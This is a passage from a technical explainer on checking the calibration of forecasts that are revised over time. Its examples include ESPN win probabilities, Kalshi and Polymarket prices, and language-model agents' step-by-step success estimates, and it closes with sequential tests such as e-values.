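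A forecaster who gave every home team 0.593 from start to finish passed the same check, since calibration does not require informative forecasts.

Equal-count bins also have a flaw when many forecasts are identical. In the defective model's opening moments, all 1,213 forecasts are 0.5, but the procedure still divides them into ten bins. Each bin has an interval that extends about 0.12 on either side, which is more than the expected error of 0.093. A single bin would have an interval of about 0.03 on either side, so one should keep identical forecasts together when there are many of them.

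### Bands that hold over the whole surface

The intervals in this procedure account for testing ten bins at each time, but not for testing at many times. At any single time, a calibrated forecaster has up to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Over 20 independent times, the chance of at least one would be as high as 64 per cent. The times are not independent, because the same games appear with the same results at each one, so the true figure lies between these two. Yeh and colleagues also smooth their curves with a moving average over 5 per cent of the game, which removes some brief false alarms but can also hide brief errors.

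The Bonferroni correction could cover all 200 combinations of time and bin, but the intervals would be about 30 per cent wider than with the correction for ten bins. That is wider than necessary when neighbouring times have nearly the same errors. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner instead use *simultaneous bands*, which account for how strongly the errors are correlated.

The procedure uses each game's forecast at 20 clock times, from the start to 95 per cent of regulation play, and groups the forecasts at each time into up to ten bins, keeping equal forecasts together. It then resamples the games with the dyadic bootstrap. Each resample shifts the calibration gap in every cell (one bin at one time) from its original value. The procedure measures these shifts in units of each cell's standard error and keeps only the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest shifts sets the width of every band.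 If the method works as intended, a calibrated forecaster has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm across all the cells.

| Sport | Games | Cells | Cells outside the bands | Typical gap per cell (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 8,265 | 196 | 2 | 0.027 |
| American football | 1,848 | 197 | 8 | 0.029 |

These games cover seven seasons of ESPN's forecasts. Carrying the last forecast forward instead of interpolating gave almost the same counts. Almost all the cells outside the bands are in the last fifth of regulation play and in the bins nearest 0 and 1. In each of these cells, the home team won either every game or none, while the average forecast was slightly less than certain.

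These few departures may not be real errors. Suppose a football cell holds 185 games with forecasts of 0.995. A calibrated forecaster has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing no upset in those games. But the bootstrap band has almost no width in a cell without upsets, so even a tiny gap between the forecast and the observed frequency falls outside it. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 185 wins out of 185 extends down to 0.98, so it would include the forecast. Checking cells without upsets using Wilson intervals, or setting the near-certain forecasts aside as Yeh and colleagues did, is therefore safer.

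Every cell away from these edges stayed inside its band. This result applies to forecasts read at fixed times, but not to forecasts chosen because they were a team's highest.

### The largest error at any one time

Some analysts want a single number in which opposite errors at different times cannot cancel out. Lin and colleagues suggest calculating the ECE separately for each group of checkpoints, such as each step of a task, and reporting the largest. In the two-week example, the largest ECE is 0.10, while the pooled ECE is zero.

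If both calculations use the same bins, the largest value is at least as large as the pooled ECE. Within a bin, the pooled gap is a weighted average of the gaps at different times. Its absolute value is therefore at most the weighted average of their absolute values, which is at most the largest of them.

For the same reason, a largest ECE well above the pooled ECE is weak evidence of miscalibration. Chance alone puts a calibrated forecaster's ECE above zero, and by more in smaller groups. Suppose only 20 questions remain open at a late checkpoint, with forecasts close to 0.7 that fall into four bins of five. A calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.17. The largest ECE across several groups therefore tends to come from a small group, where chance inflates it most.

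To read the number, one has to know what a calibrated forecaster would have scored on the same data. Lin and colleagues call this comparison a *calibrated null* and obtain it by simulation:

1. Keep the number of forecasts at each checkpoint, the grouping and the bins.
2. Simulate outcomes for a forecaster who is calibrated at every checkpoint.
3. Calculate the largest ECE, the pooled ECE and their ratio.
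4. Repeat this thousands of times and see where the real ratio falls.

A simple way to simulate outcomes is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each question and count the event as having happened at every checkpoint where the forecast exceeds that number. Each checkpoint is then calibrated, and an unchanged forecast keeps the same outcome. The simulation should not draw a new outcome for every forecast, because each question has only one.

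In simulations based on 300 runs of a language model answering questions, Lin and colleagues found that a calibrated forecaster's largest ECE was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE, with 95 per cent of ratios between 1.13 and 5.02. The model's stated chances of success had a ratio of 2.3, well within this range, although their signed gaps changed greatly from step to step. The ratio did not reflect this change, partly because it excluded steps with fewer than 30 forecasts, where the signed gaps were largest. It is better to report small groups with their signed gaps and counts than to omit them.

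### Fitting a smooth surface

Bins treat a forecast of 0.69 on Monday and one of 0.71 on Tuesday as unrelated. A regression can use both to estimate one gradual pattern. The recalibration line for a single moment had an intercept and a slope, and one can let both change with time:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a₀ + a₁t + (b₀ + b₁t) · ln[p/(1 − p)].

For a calibrated forecaster, b₀ is 1 and the other three coefficients are zero. If a₁ is positive, the forecasts become too low, or less excessively high, over time. If b₁ is negative, they become more extreme than the evidence supports, or less overcautious, over time.

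In the two-week example, with t = 0 in the first week and t = 1 in the second, the slope is 1.62 in both weeks and the intercept falls from 0.83 to −0.83. A regression on the pooled forecasts would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the same values as for calibrated forecasts.

This model estimates four parameters instead of a separate value for each of 200 cells, so it can work with far fewer questions. It will miss errors confined to a narrow range of probabilities, and it will miss an error that appears only halfway through unless the analyst adds a curved term in t. As before, the standard errors have to come from resampling whole questions. The analyst also has to define t so that an observer could have known its value at the time.

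A compromise is to fit a separate line in each of several time ranges. The fitted pattern is then smooth in probability but can change in any way from one time range to the next.

### Prediction markets by subject and horizon

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) applied this compromise to 353 million trades, made up to the end of 2025, in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Le grouped the trades by subject and by the time left until the contract closed, left out prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents, and fitted an intercept and slope to each group. The table gives some of the slopes for Kalshi. A slope above 1 indicates that prices were too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 indicates that they were too extreme.

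| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon. With an intercept of zero, a slope of 1.83 means that a political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before its close had about an 83 per cent chance of paying out. Weather prices were too extreme near the end. In the last hour, a contract priced at 90 cents would have about an 82 per cent chance of paying out. Sports prices were much too close to 50 cents more than a month before the close, but nearly calibrated in the last week.

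Le also checked the slopes with methods that don't assume a particular curve. Using isotonic regression, Le estimated that a contract priced at 75 cents had an 89 per cent chance of paying out in politics and a 69 per cent chance in weather. Politics had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.117, against 0.022 or less for every other subject. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, with an average slope of 1.45 over the seven horizons that Le considered reliable. The two shortest horizons were unusable because Polymarket's recorded trade times could be off by about three hours.

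The differences between horizons are harder to interpret, because different contracts trade at different horizons. A contract on tomorrow's temperature has no price a month ahead. Le therefore repeated the analysis with the 2,859 contracts that had trades in all four broad time ranges. Political prices were still too close to 50% in every range, with slopes between 1.24 and 1.63, and the slope for sports still rose with the horizon. The slopes for weather and cryptocurrency became erratic, so their trends in the table may partly reflect differences in which contracts were trading.

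The one political slope below 1, which was 0.93 between one and three hours before the close, is also the result of combining groups of contracts with different slopes. Contracts about the Trump administration supplied 63 per cent of those trades and had a slope of 1.08, contracts about the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81, and a small group about the Biden administration had a negative slope.

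Le counts time back from the contract's close, which is another reason for caution. If contracts close early when the event happens, counting this way can make even perfect forecasts look miscalibrated.

The large number of trades also makes the slopes look more precise than they are. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades come from 6,609 contracts, which Le grouped into only 850 events for resampling. Standard errors that account for correlation between trades in the same event are roughly 50 times as large as those that treat every trade as independent. After this correction, about half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes was estimation noise, but the finding that political prices are overcautious still held. The table also gives more weight to larger trades, and counting every trade equally lowers the political slopes by 0.33 on average.

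### How many questions a surface needs

Adding clock times to a surface reduces statistical power less than adding bins does. Each question has a forecast at every clock time while it remains open but falls into only one bin at a time, so more bins mean fewer questions in each. Adding either also makes the correction for multiple checks stricter.

The table shows roughly how many questions are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting overprediction in a given cell, with a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm across all cells. It assumes stated probabilities near 0.5, which need the most data. It also uses the Bonferroni correction, so simultaneous bands would need somewhat fewer questions.

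| Check | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap at one time | 780 | 190 |
| Signed gap at each of 20 times | 1,490 | 370 |
| Five bins at each of 4 times | 7,450 | 1,850 |
| Ten bins at one time | 13,300 | 3,300 |
| Ten bins at each of 20 times | 20,200 | 5,000 |

These figures assume that the questions are unrelated and stay open until the last checkpoint. If half of them resolve before a late checkpoint, testing calibration there equally well requires starting with twice as many.

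By the same calculation, the single season that Yeh and colleagues used is enough to reliably detect gaps in the middle bins only if they are about 0.16 or larger, even without correcting for the number of time points. The surface for 8,265 basketball games could show gaps as small as about 0.08, but the one for 1,848 football games could show only gaps of about 0.16 or larger. ESPN's clean results therefore rule out large errors in the middle of the probability range, but not moderate ones.

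Tests of language models usually have far fewer questions. Splitting the 330 news questions that Goel and colleagues used into ten bins would leave 33 in each, too few for a useful surface. But 330 unrelated questions are enough to detect a signed gap of 0.10 at each of four checkpoints, if most are still open at the last one. At this size, it is better to report those four gaps with their intervals, fit the regression with time, and draw a reliability diagram only for the checkpoint that matters most to users.

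## Language models that state their chance of success at every step

A language model working through a multi-step task can state how likely it is to complete the whole task, or how likely its current step is to be right. Only the estimates for the whole task form a forecast stream, because each step's estimate refers to a different event.

### Why step confidences do not multiply into a chance of success

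If a task needs every step to go right, multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong chance of success even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and the model states 0.5 for both. The product is 0.25. But if both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the task never succeeds.

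In general, if the steps have success rates p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Multiplying the chances of success at each step is safe only if each chance is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. Even then, the product equals the chance of overall success only if the model cannot repair a mistake, and a model that opens the wrong document can usually go back.

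Lin and colleagues measured these effects in the simulated household chores of ALFWorld, where a built-in planner shows whether an action moved the model further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49 per cent chance of getting through them without a mistake. The actual chance was 62 per cent, because mistakes clustered in the same runs. After its first mistake, the model got back to where it had been in about 60 per cent of cases, but only 10 per cent of those runs succeeded, since the repair used up steps.

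Multiplying confidences also compounds overconfidence. In another of their experiments, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. It got 73 to 79 per cent of the individual questions right while stating confidences of 0.90 to 0.98. The product of the four confidences averaged between 0.65 and 0.91, but the model answered all four correctly in only 29 to 42 per cent of the chains.

### Forecasts of the final answer on 300 questions

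It is therefore better to ask the model directly for its chance of success. Lin and colleagues did this in the document look-up runs described earlier. Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions. At each step it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct, which produced 954 forecasts.

Their main measure, *trajectory-checkpoint ECE*, is the ordinary expected calibration error over the forecasts from all checkpoints, with each forecast compared with the final outcome of its run. It came to 0.125, but the signed gaps at each step are much more informative.

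| Step | Runs still going | Of these, succeeded in the end | Average forecast | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 197 (66%) | 0.49 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 197 (66%) | 0.63 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 174 (68%) | 0.84 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 19 (35%) | 0.62 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 8 (28%) | 0.56 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 (13%) | 0.45 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

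The forecasts were too low at the start of a run, with an average gap of −0.096 over the first two steps, and much too high near the end, with an average gap of +0.286 over the last three. These errors nearly cancelled, so the average gap over all 954 forecasts was about +0.01. Few runs reached the late steps, but chance does not explain the drift. When Lin and colleagues resampled whole runs, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the early and late gaps was 0.248 to 0.505.

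They then corrected the forecasts with a single isotonic curve, fitted on half of the runs and applied to the other half. The pooled error fell to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but the last column shows that the late gaps stayed about as large as before. The correction removed more than half of the gap at the first step and nearly all of it at the third. A single curve corrects a forecast of 0.6 the same way at step 2 and step 5, and 855 of the 954 forecasts came from the first three steps. Fixing the late forecasts would require a correction that also uses the step number, and even that would be imprecise because only 55 runs went past the third step.

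### Why failures dominate the late steps

The share of runs that succeeded fell from 66 per cent at the first step to 13 per cent at the sixth, because runs that go well tend to finish early. Of the 300 runs, 197 succeeded, and only 19 of these were still going at step 4. Of the 103 that failed, 36 were still going. The chance of success for a run that reaches step 4 is therefore

19 / (19 + 36) = 0.345.

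Suppose a forecaster states the overall success rate of 0.657 at every step. Its forecast is calibrated at the first step but 0.31 too high at the fourth. To remain calibrated, it has to lower its forecast when a run goes on longer than successful runs usually do. The correct forecast in the two-day example dropped on Tuesday for the same reason.

This is a fair demand to make of a model, because it can count the steps it has taken.

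The imbalance grows when the step limit is high. In ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 31.7 per cent of its runs, but only 11 per cent of its forecasts came from successful runs, because each failed run contributed many more forecasts than each successful one.

### A forecaster that only counts steps

Since the step number is so informative, a model's stated forecasts should at least beat a forecaster that uses only that number. Lin and colleagues built such a forecaster, a logistic regression that predicts success from the number of steps taken, and compared its calibration, Brier score and AUROC with the model's. The AUROC here is the chance that a random forecast from a successful run is higher than a random forecast from a failed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

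| Model and task | Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Model | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Step count | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Model | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Step count | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Model | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Step count | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, none of the differences between the two forecasters remained statistically significant after correction for the twelve comparisons that Lin and colleagues made. In ALFWorld, the step count did better on all three measures for both models, and every difference remained significant after the correction. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its forecasts were usually higher in the runs that failed, so an operator would have done better to ignore them than to trust them.

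The ALFWorld results come from 512 runs for Qwen and 416 for Llama, over the same 134 games. Both models' forecasts drifted toward overconfidence, as they did on HotpotQA. Qwen's forecasts were 0.117 too low over the first ten steps and 0.420 too high over the last ten. Llama's were 0.301 too high at the start and 0.832 too high at the end. Qwen also stated its confidence in each action, and this was too low at every step, by 0.31 over the last ten. Someone who checks only one kind of confidence may therefore learn little about the other, even for the same model in the same run.

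Recalibrating Llama's forecasts with an isotonic curve cut their ECE to below 0.001, but only by replacing them with values close to a constant 0.11, the share of forecasts that came from successful runs. The recalibrated forecasts had a Brier score of 0.098, no better than a constant forecast of 0.11 would get (0.11 × 0.89).

These three models are fairly small. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since superseded. Gemini answered more questions correctly (71.7 per cent), but its ECE was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5-32B. Its forecasts were too high at every step, by 0.245 early in the runs and 0.608 late. The late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, and its interval runs from 0.333 to 0.843. Gemini's runs averaged 2.7 steps, too few for the step count to be useful. The step-count forecaster had an AUROC of 0.495, and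 Gemini's own forecasts ranked the runs significantly better.

### Larger models on longer tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were among the strongest at the start of 2026. Each model attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files. A second copy of the model then read the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of each run and estimated the chance that the run would succeed. Another copy judged the finished work.

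| Model | Actual success rate | Forecast at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Overconfidence shrank during these runs, whereas it grew in those of Lin and colleagues. Much of the disagreement may come from how progress through a run is measured. At 75 per cent of its own length, every run is still going, so the success rate is the same as at the start. At a fixed step number, many successful runs have already ended, so the success rate among the remaining runs is lower. A forecast that falls as a run continues can therefore look increasingly well calibrated at percentages of run length, yet fall too slowly to match the success rate at fixed step numbers. Only fixed step numbers are safe points at which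 to check calibration.

The falling forecasts were also little help in identifying the runs that would fail. Average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within 0.05 of each other, and Claude's fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded (0.46) than in those that failed (0.38). At the 75 per cent mark, the AUROC was 0.53 for GPT, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude. The rebound in the last column shows how much the forecasts depend on the question asked and the material shown. Claude's average rose from 0.17 on a partial run to 0.61 on the finished work. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copies to look for bugs first, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

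Weak forecasts in the middle of a run may simply reflect how little anyone could know by then. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models with up to a trillion parameters to state their confidence at every step as they worked on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. The average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 when 90 per cent of the way through, and 0.85 at the end.

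Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87 per cent of the runs contained at least one point where the model dropped its line of search, and the average run had 8.5 such points. Confidence stated before the last change had almost no correlation with the outcome, while confidence stated five steps after it had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5. The early numbers may partly describe the current line of search instead of the whole task. However, a forecast can be calibrated and still have a low AUROC. In the coin example, the exact forecast before the first toss is 0.5 in every run, so it cannot rank the runs.

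A model's internal activity may hold information missing from its stated forecasts. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained statistical readouts of that activity on three kinds of coding task. For each of three models and each kind of task, one of these readouts had a better AUROC and Brier score than methods based on the probabilities of the model's words. But they made only one prediction per completed run, so the results do not show how early the information appears.

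### Training a model on its final outcomes

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes a way to train these forecasts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempts each ALFWorld task six times. When a run ends, every forecast c in it receives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is one minus the Brier score, so on its own it encourages honest forecasts.

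Four versions of this reward cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the model's success rate stayed at about 20 per cent. The paper acknowledges that much of the gain came from learning the base rate. Only about 5 per cent of the forecasts came from successful runs, again because failed runs last longer and so contain more forecasts. Training lowered the model's average forecast from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

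Comparing the models with constant forecasts shows how much of the improvement this explains. The share of forecasts from successful runs varied between 4.6 and 5.7 per cent across the trained and untrained models. A model that forecast its own share at every step would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained models' Brier scores covered the same range. They did somewhat better in the first three steps, scoring 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant forecast.

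Part of the remaining error comes from the reward itself. To keep forecasts away from 0 and 1, one version added a bonus of 0.4c(1 − c). If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward then peaks at

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4

instead of at p. A model that believes its chance is 0.05 does best by stating 0.18. In this version the average forecast ended up at 0.16, about 0.11 above the success rate, and the ECE was 0.115.

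Two other versions used a bonus for forecasts that differed from the average, and their forecasts still drifted over time. In the first three steps, their forecasts averaged 10 and 11 per cent, although nearly 20 per cent of the runs went on to succeed. Over all steps, their average forecasts were above the success rate.

To find out what the model had learned beyond the base rate, the paper calculates the AUROC in four ways, which differ in the forecasts they compare.

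| Forecasts compared | Steps | Untrained | Trained, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | First three | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Average forecasts of different tasks | First three | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Successes and failures on the same task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| The same task at the same step | All | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The first comparison improved in all four versions, which could mean that the model learned which tasks are hard, which attempts are going badly, or how long it has been working. Comparing different tasks isolates difficulty, and all four of those estimates rose, one of them by clearly more than chance. There was no clear change when attempts at the same task were compared, which removes the effect of difficulty, but these estimates are imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after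 training. The model therefore seems to have learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts would fail. At the first step, before any feedback from the game, the AUROC for all forecasts rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

Matching the step number matters because a forecaster can score well just by lowering its forecast at every step. Over all steps of the untrained model's runs, such a forecaster has an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the model itself. In the first three steps, this forecaster is no better than guessing.

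In a second text game, TextWorld, training did seem to help the model distinguish between attempts at the same task. The AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. But a control model that earned rewards only for stating its forecasts in the right format did about as well, so the gain may not come from the calibration reward.

### Conversations in which the answer changes

In a conversation, a model may give a new answer at every turn, and its confidence refers to a different answer each time. These confidences are not a stream of forecasts of one event, so they need not form a martingale. If each turn adds a clue that makes the answers more accurate, confidence should rise predictably. One can still check calibration separately at each turn.

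In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models clues about a secret object or city, one at a time, and asked for a guess and a confidence after each clue. When guessing cities, Llama 3.1 70B was right 19 per cent of the time, and its average stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 66 percentage points. The difference fell to 5 points when the researchers instead asked whether the clues so far were enough to prove that the guess was the only possible answer, and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its confidence.

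These figures come from a measure that groups turns by the fraction of the conversation completed, which is unknown until the conversation ends. The city and object data also exclude conversations that never reached the right answer. The measure compares only average confidence with average accuracy in each group, so overconfidence on some turns can cancel underconfidence on others.

The researchers also tested whether confidence responds to information or just to the length of the conversation. They replaced a clue with an empty exchange, in which the user only confirmed that a hint was valid. Llama 3.1 8B's estimate that its guess was true rose by 11.8 points after the empty exchange and by 9.7 after a real clue. On the question about sufficient clues, the larger Llama model's confidence fell from 14 to 3 per cent after an empty exchange. This fall is also an error, because an exchange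 with no information gives no reason to revise a probability in either direction, though the researchers treat such falls as a sign that the method tracks evidence.

Users can also push a model towards a worse answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models trivia questions and then tried to talk them out of their answers. They measured confidence by the probability of the words in each answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE rose from 0.064 on the first answer to 0.264 on the second. Pooling all turns gave an ECE of 0.094, which hides most of this increase. A small network that read the model's internal activity reduced the ECE to 0.050 and 0.023 on the two turns. It was trained to match the accuracy at each turn separately, so early and late errors could not cancel.

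## Testing calibration while outcomes are still arriving

People who depend on a forecaster usually want to know that something is wrong before the last outcome is in. Methods for checking forecasts as outcomes arrive were first developed for a simple case, in which the forecaster gives one probability per event and learns each outcome before giving the next probability. A meteorologist who announces every evening the chance of rain tomorrow works this way. Continuously revised forecasts don't fit this case, and the methods fail on them unless adapted.

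### Dawid's theorem

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked what forecasters who obey the laws of probability should expect of their own records. Let pᵢ be the forecast for day i and Yᵢ the outcome. A tester picks some of the days, setting ξᵢ = 1 for a chosen day and 0 for the others. The choice may depend on anything known the evening before, including the forecast itself and all earlier outcomes, but not on the day's own weather. Dawid proved that if the tester goes on choosing days for ever, then

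Σ ξᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) / Σ ξᵢ → 0

with probability one, according to the forecaster's own beliefs. In other words, the forecaster has to be certain that the average forecast on the chosen days will match the frequency of rain on those days.

Selecting the days with forecasts near 0.3 gives the ordinary check of calibration, but other selections can find faults that a reliability diagram misses. Dawid's example is a forecaster who treats the days as tosses of one biased coin and, after r wet days out of n, gives the probability of rain as (r + 1)/(n + 2). These forecasts approach the overall frequency of rain and look calibrated. But if rain tends to follow rain, they are too low on days after a wet day, and a tester who selects only those days will find the error.

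The theorem implies that coherent forecasters must give zero probability to being miscalibrated, however bad their record, even though real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherent belief. It is useful to a tester, though, because the forecasts imply what the record should look like, so a bad record is evidence against them.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, found that forecasters who know all earlier outcomes when they make each forecast always expect to be calibrated, but those who don't may not. For example, suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 200 events, and one election will determine whether all of them happen or none do. This forecaster can be sure that the frequency will not be 70 per cent.

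### A test that does not need independence

In 1993, Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid published a weighted z test that turns the theorem into a test for a finite number of forecasts. The statistic z is Σ ξᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) divided by √(Σ ξᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where each weight ξᵢ can now be any number fixed before the outcome Yᵢ is known. The test was used earlier for unrelated questions, but it also works when today's weather depends heavily on yesterday's. The forecaster knows each outcome before stating the next probability, so a calibrated forecaster's errors are uncorrelated even when the outcomes are correlated, and the variances of the weighted errors add up. As Lai and colleagues explain, the running sum of the weighted errors is a martingale, and under some conditions on the weights a central limit theorem for martingales makes z approximately normal.

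Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days overall but on half of the days that follow a wet day, and a forecaster says 0.3 every evening. The signed gap over a year is about zero. Setting ξ = 1 after wet days and 0 otherwise leaves about 110 days. About 55 of these are wet, but the forecasts imply 33. The denominator of z is √(110 × 0.21) = 4.8, so z = (55 − 33) / 4.8 = 4.6.

The weights can also come from a rival forecaster who has no more information than the first. With ξ = p′ − p, where p′ is the rival's forecast, a large positive z means the outcomes tended to differ from p in the direction of p′.

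### Passing the test without knowing anything

In 1998 Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. No fixed rule can achieve this, because if the rule is known, it could rain exactly on the days when the forecast is below 0.5. Oakes (1985) gave a version with random weather, in which the chance of rain always differs from the forecast. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this problem by choosing each forecast partly at random, so that the outcome cannot depend on the exact number.

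Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, extended the result from calibration to any given set of statistical tests. They treat a test as a gambler who, before each forecast, announces a stake S(p) for every probability p the forecaster might state. The gambler then wins S(p)(Y − p), where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a positive stake is a bet on yes. The forecaster says 1 if the gambler would still bet on yes at that forecast, or 0 if the gambler would bet on no at that forecast, and in either case the gambler cannot win. Otherwise the gambler switches from yes to no at some forecast in between, and the forecaster picks at random between two values just either side of the switch, with probabilities that make the average stake zero. The gambler's expected winnings are then close to zero whatever the outcome.

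If the stake changes continuously with the forecast probability p, the forecaster doesn't need to randomize, because the stake is zero at some p and the forecaster can state that probability. *Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) builds forecasting algorithms on this idea.

Dawid considered forecasters who shade their probabilities to appear better calibrated, and replied that this would not keep them calibrated on arbitrary selections of days. That reply is weaker now because a forecaster can prepare for any list of selections announced in advance. But the forecaster must see the list, and must also see every outcome before making the next forecast. A tester can withhold the choice of weights until the forecasts are in. A proper score will also distinguish such a forecaster from one who knows something about the weather. Passing a test known in advance is therefore weak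 evidence of knowledge, although failing a calibration test is still evidence of a fault.

### Looking more than once

A z test has its stated error rate only if the analyst decides beforehand when to calculate z. Suppose the analyst instead calculates z at regular intervals and stops as soon as it is outside ±1.96. If the forecaster is calibrated and plenty of outcomes arrive between looks, the chance of a false alarm rises with each look as follows:

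| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

If an analyst keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually. Testing only when the forecasts seem to be doing badly makes little difference, because the timing of the test still depends on the data. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, regard this as normal in economic forecasting, where institutions monitor their models continuously and test them when they become worried.

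An analyst who knows the number of looks in advance can correct for it. *E-values* remove the need to know. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. For a single forecast one can use

E = 1 + λ(Y − p),

where the analyst fixes λ before the outcome. If p is the right probability, Y − p averages zero and E averages 1. A positive λ is a bet that the forecast is too low, and a negative λ a bet that it is too high. To keep E from going below zero, λ has to lie between −1/(1 − p) and 1/p, which for a forecast of 0.7 means between −3.33 and 1.43. It is wise to stay well inside these limits. At either end, one unlucky outcome makes E zero, and the evidence can never recover.

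When each outcome arrives before the next forecast, one multiplies the factors:

Mₙ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₙ.

This is the capital of a gambler who starts with 1, bets at the forecaster's own odds and reinvests everything. If the forecasts are right, no betting strategy makes money on average. *Ville's inequality* says how unlikely it is that the gambler ever gets rich:

P(M ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching c. Because the bets are fair, the expected capital on stopping is at most 1. That expectation is also at least c times the chance of reaching c, so the chance is at most 1/c. An analyst can therefore check M after every outcome and reject the forecasts as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm however long the test runs.

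Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests interpreting the capital using a scale that Harold Jeffreys devised for a related measure of evidence. Values from about 3 to 10 are substantial evidence against the forecaster, values above 10 are strong evidence, and values above 100 are decisive.

### An example with forecasts of 0.7

Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 on a series of unrelated questions, and the analyst suspects that the true frequency is 0.6. A natural factor is the outcome's probability under the suspected frequency divided by its probability under the forecast. This is 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for a yes and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for a no, which corresponds to λ = −0.476. If 0.7 is right, the factor averages 0.7 × 0.857 + 0.3 × 1.333 = 1.

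If 0.6 is right, the logarithm of M grows on average by

0.6 ln 0.857 + 0.4 ln 1.333 = 0.0226

per question. Reaching 20 means reaching a logarithm of 3.00, which takes about 133 questions at this rate. Luck matters a great deal. About half of such tests would finish within roughly 100 questions, and about 8 per cent would need more than 300.

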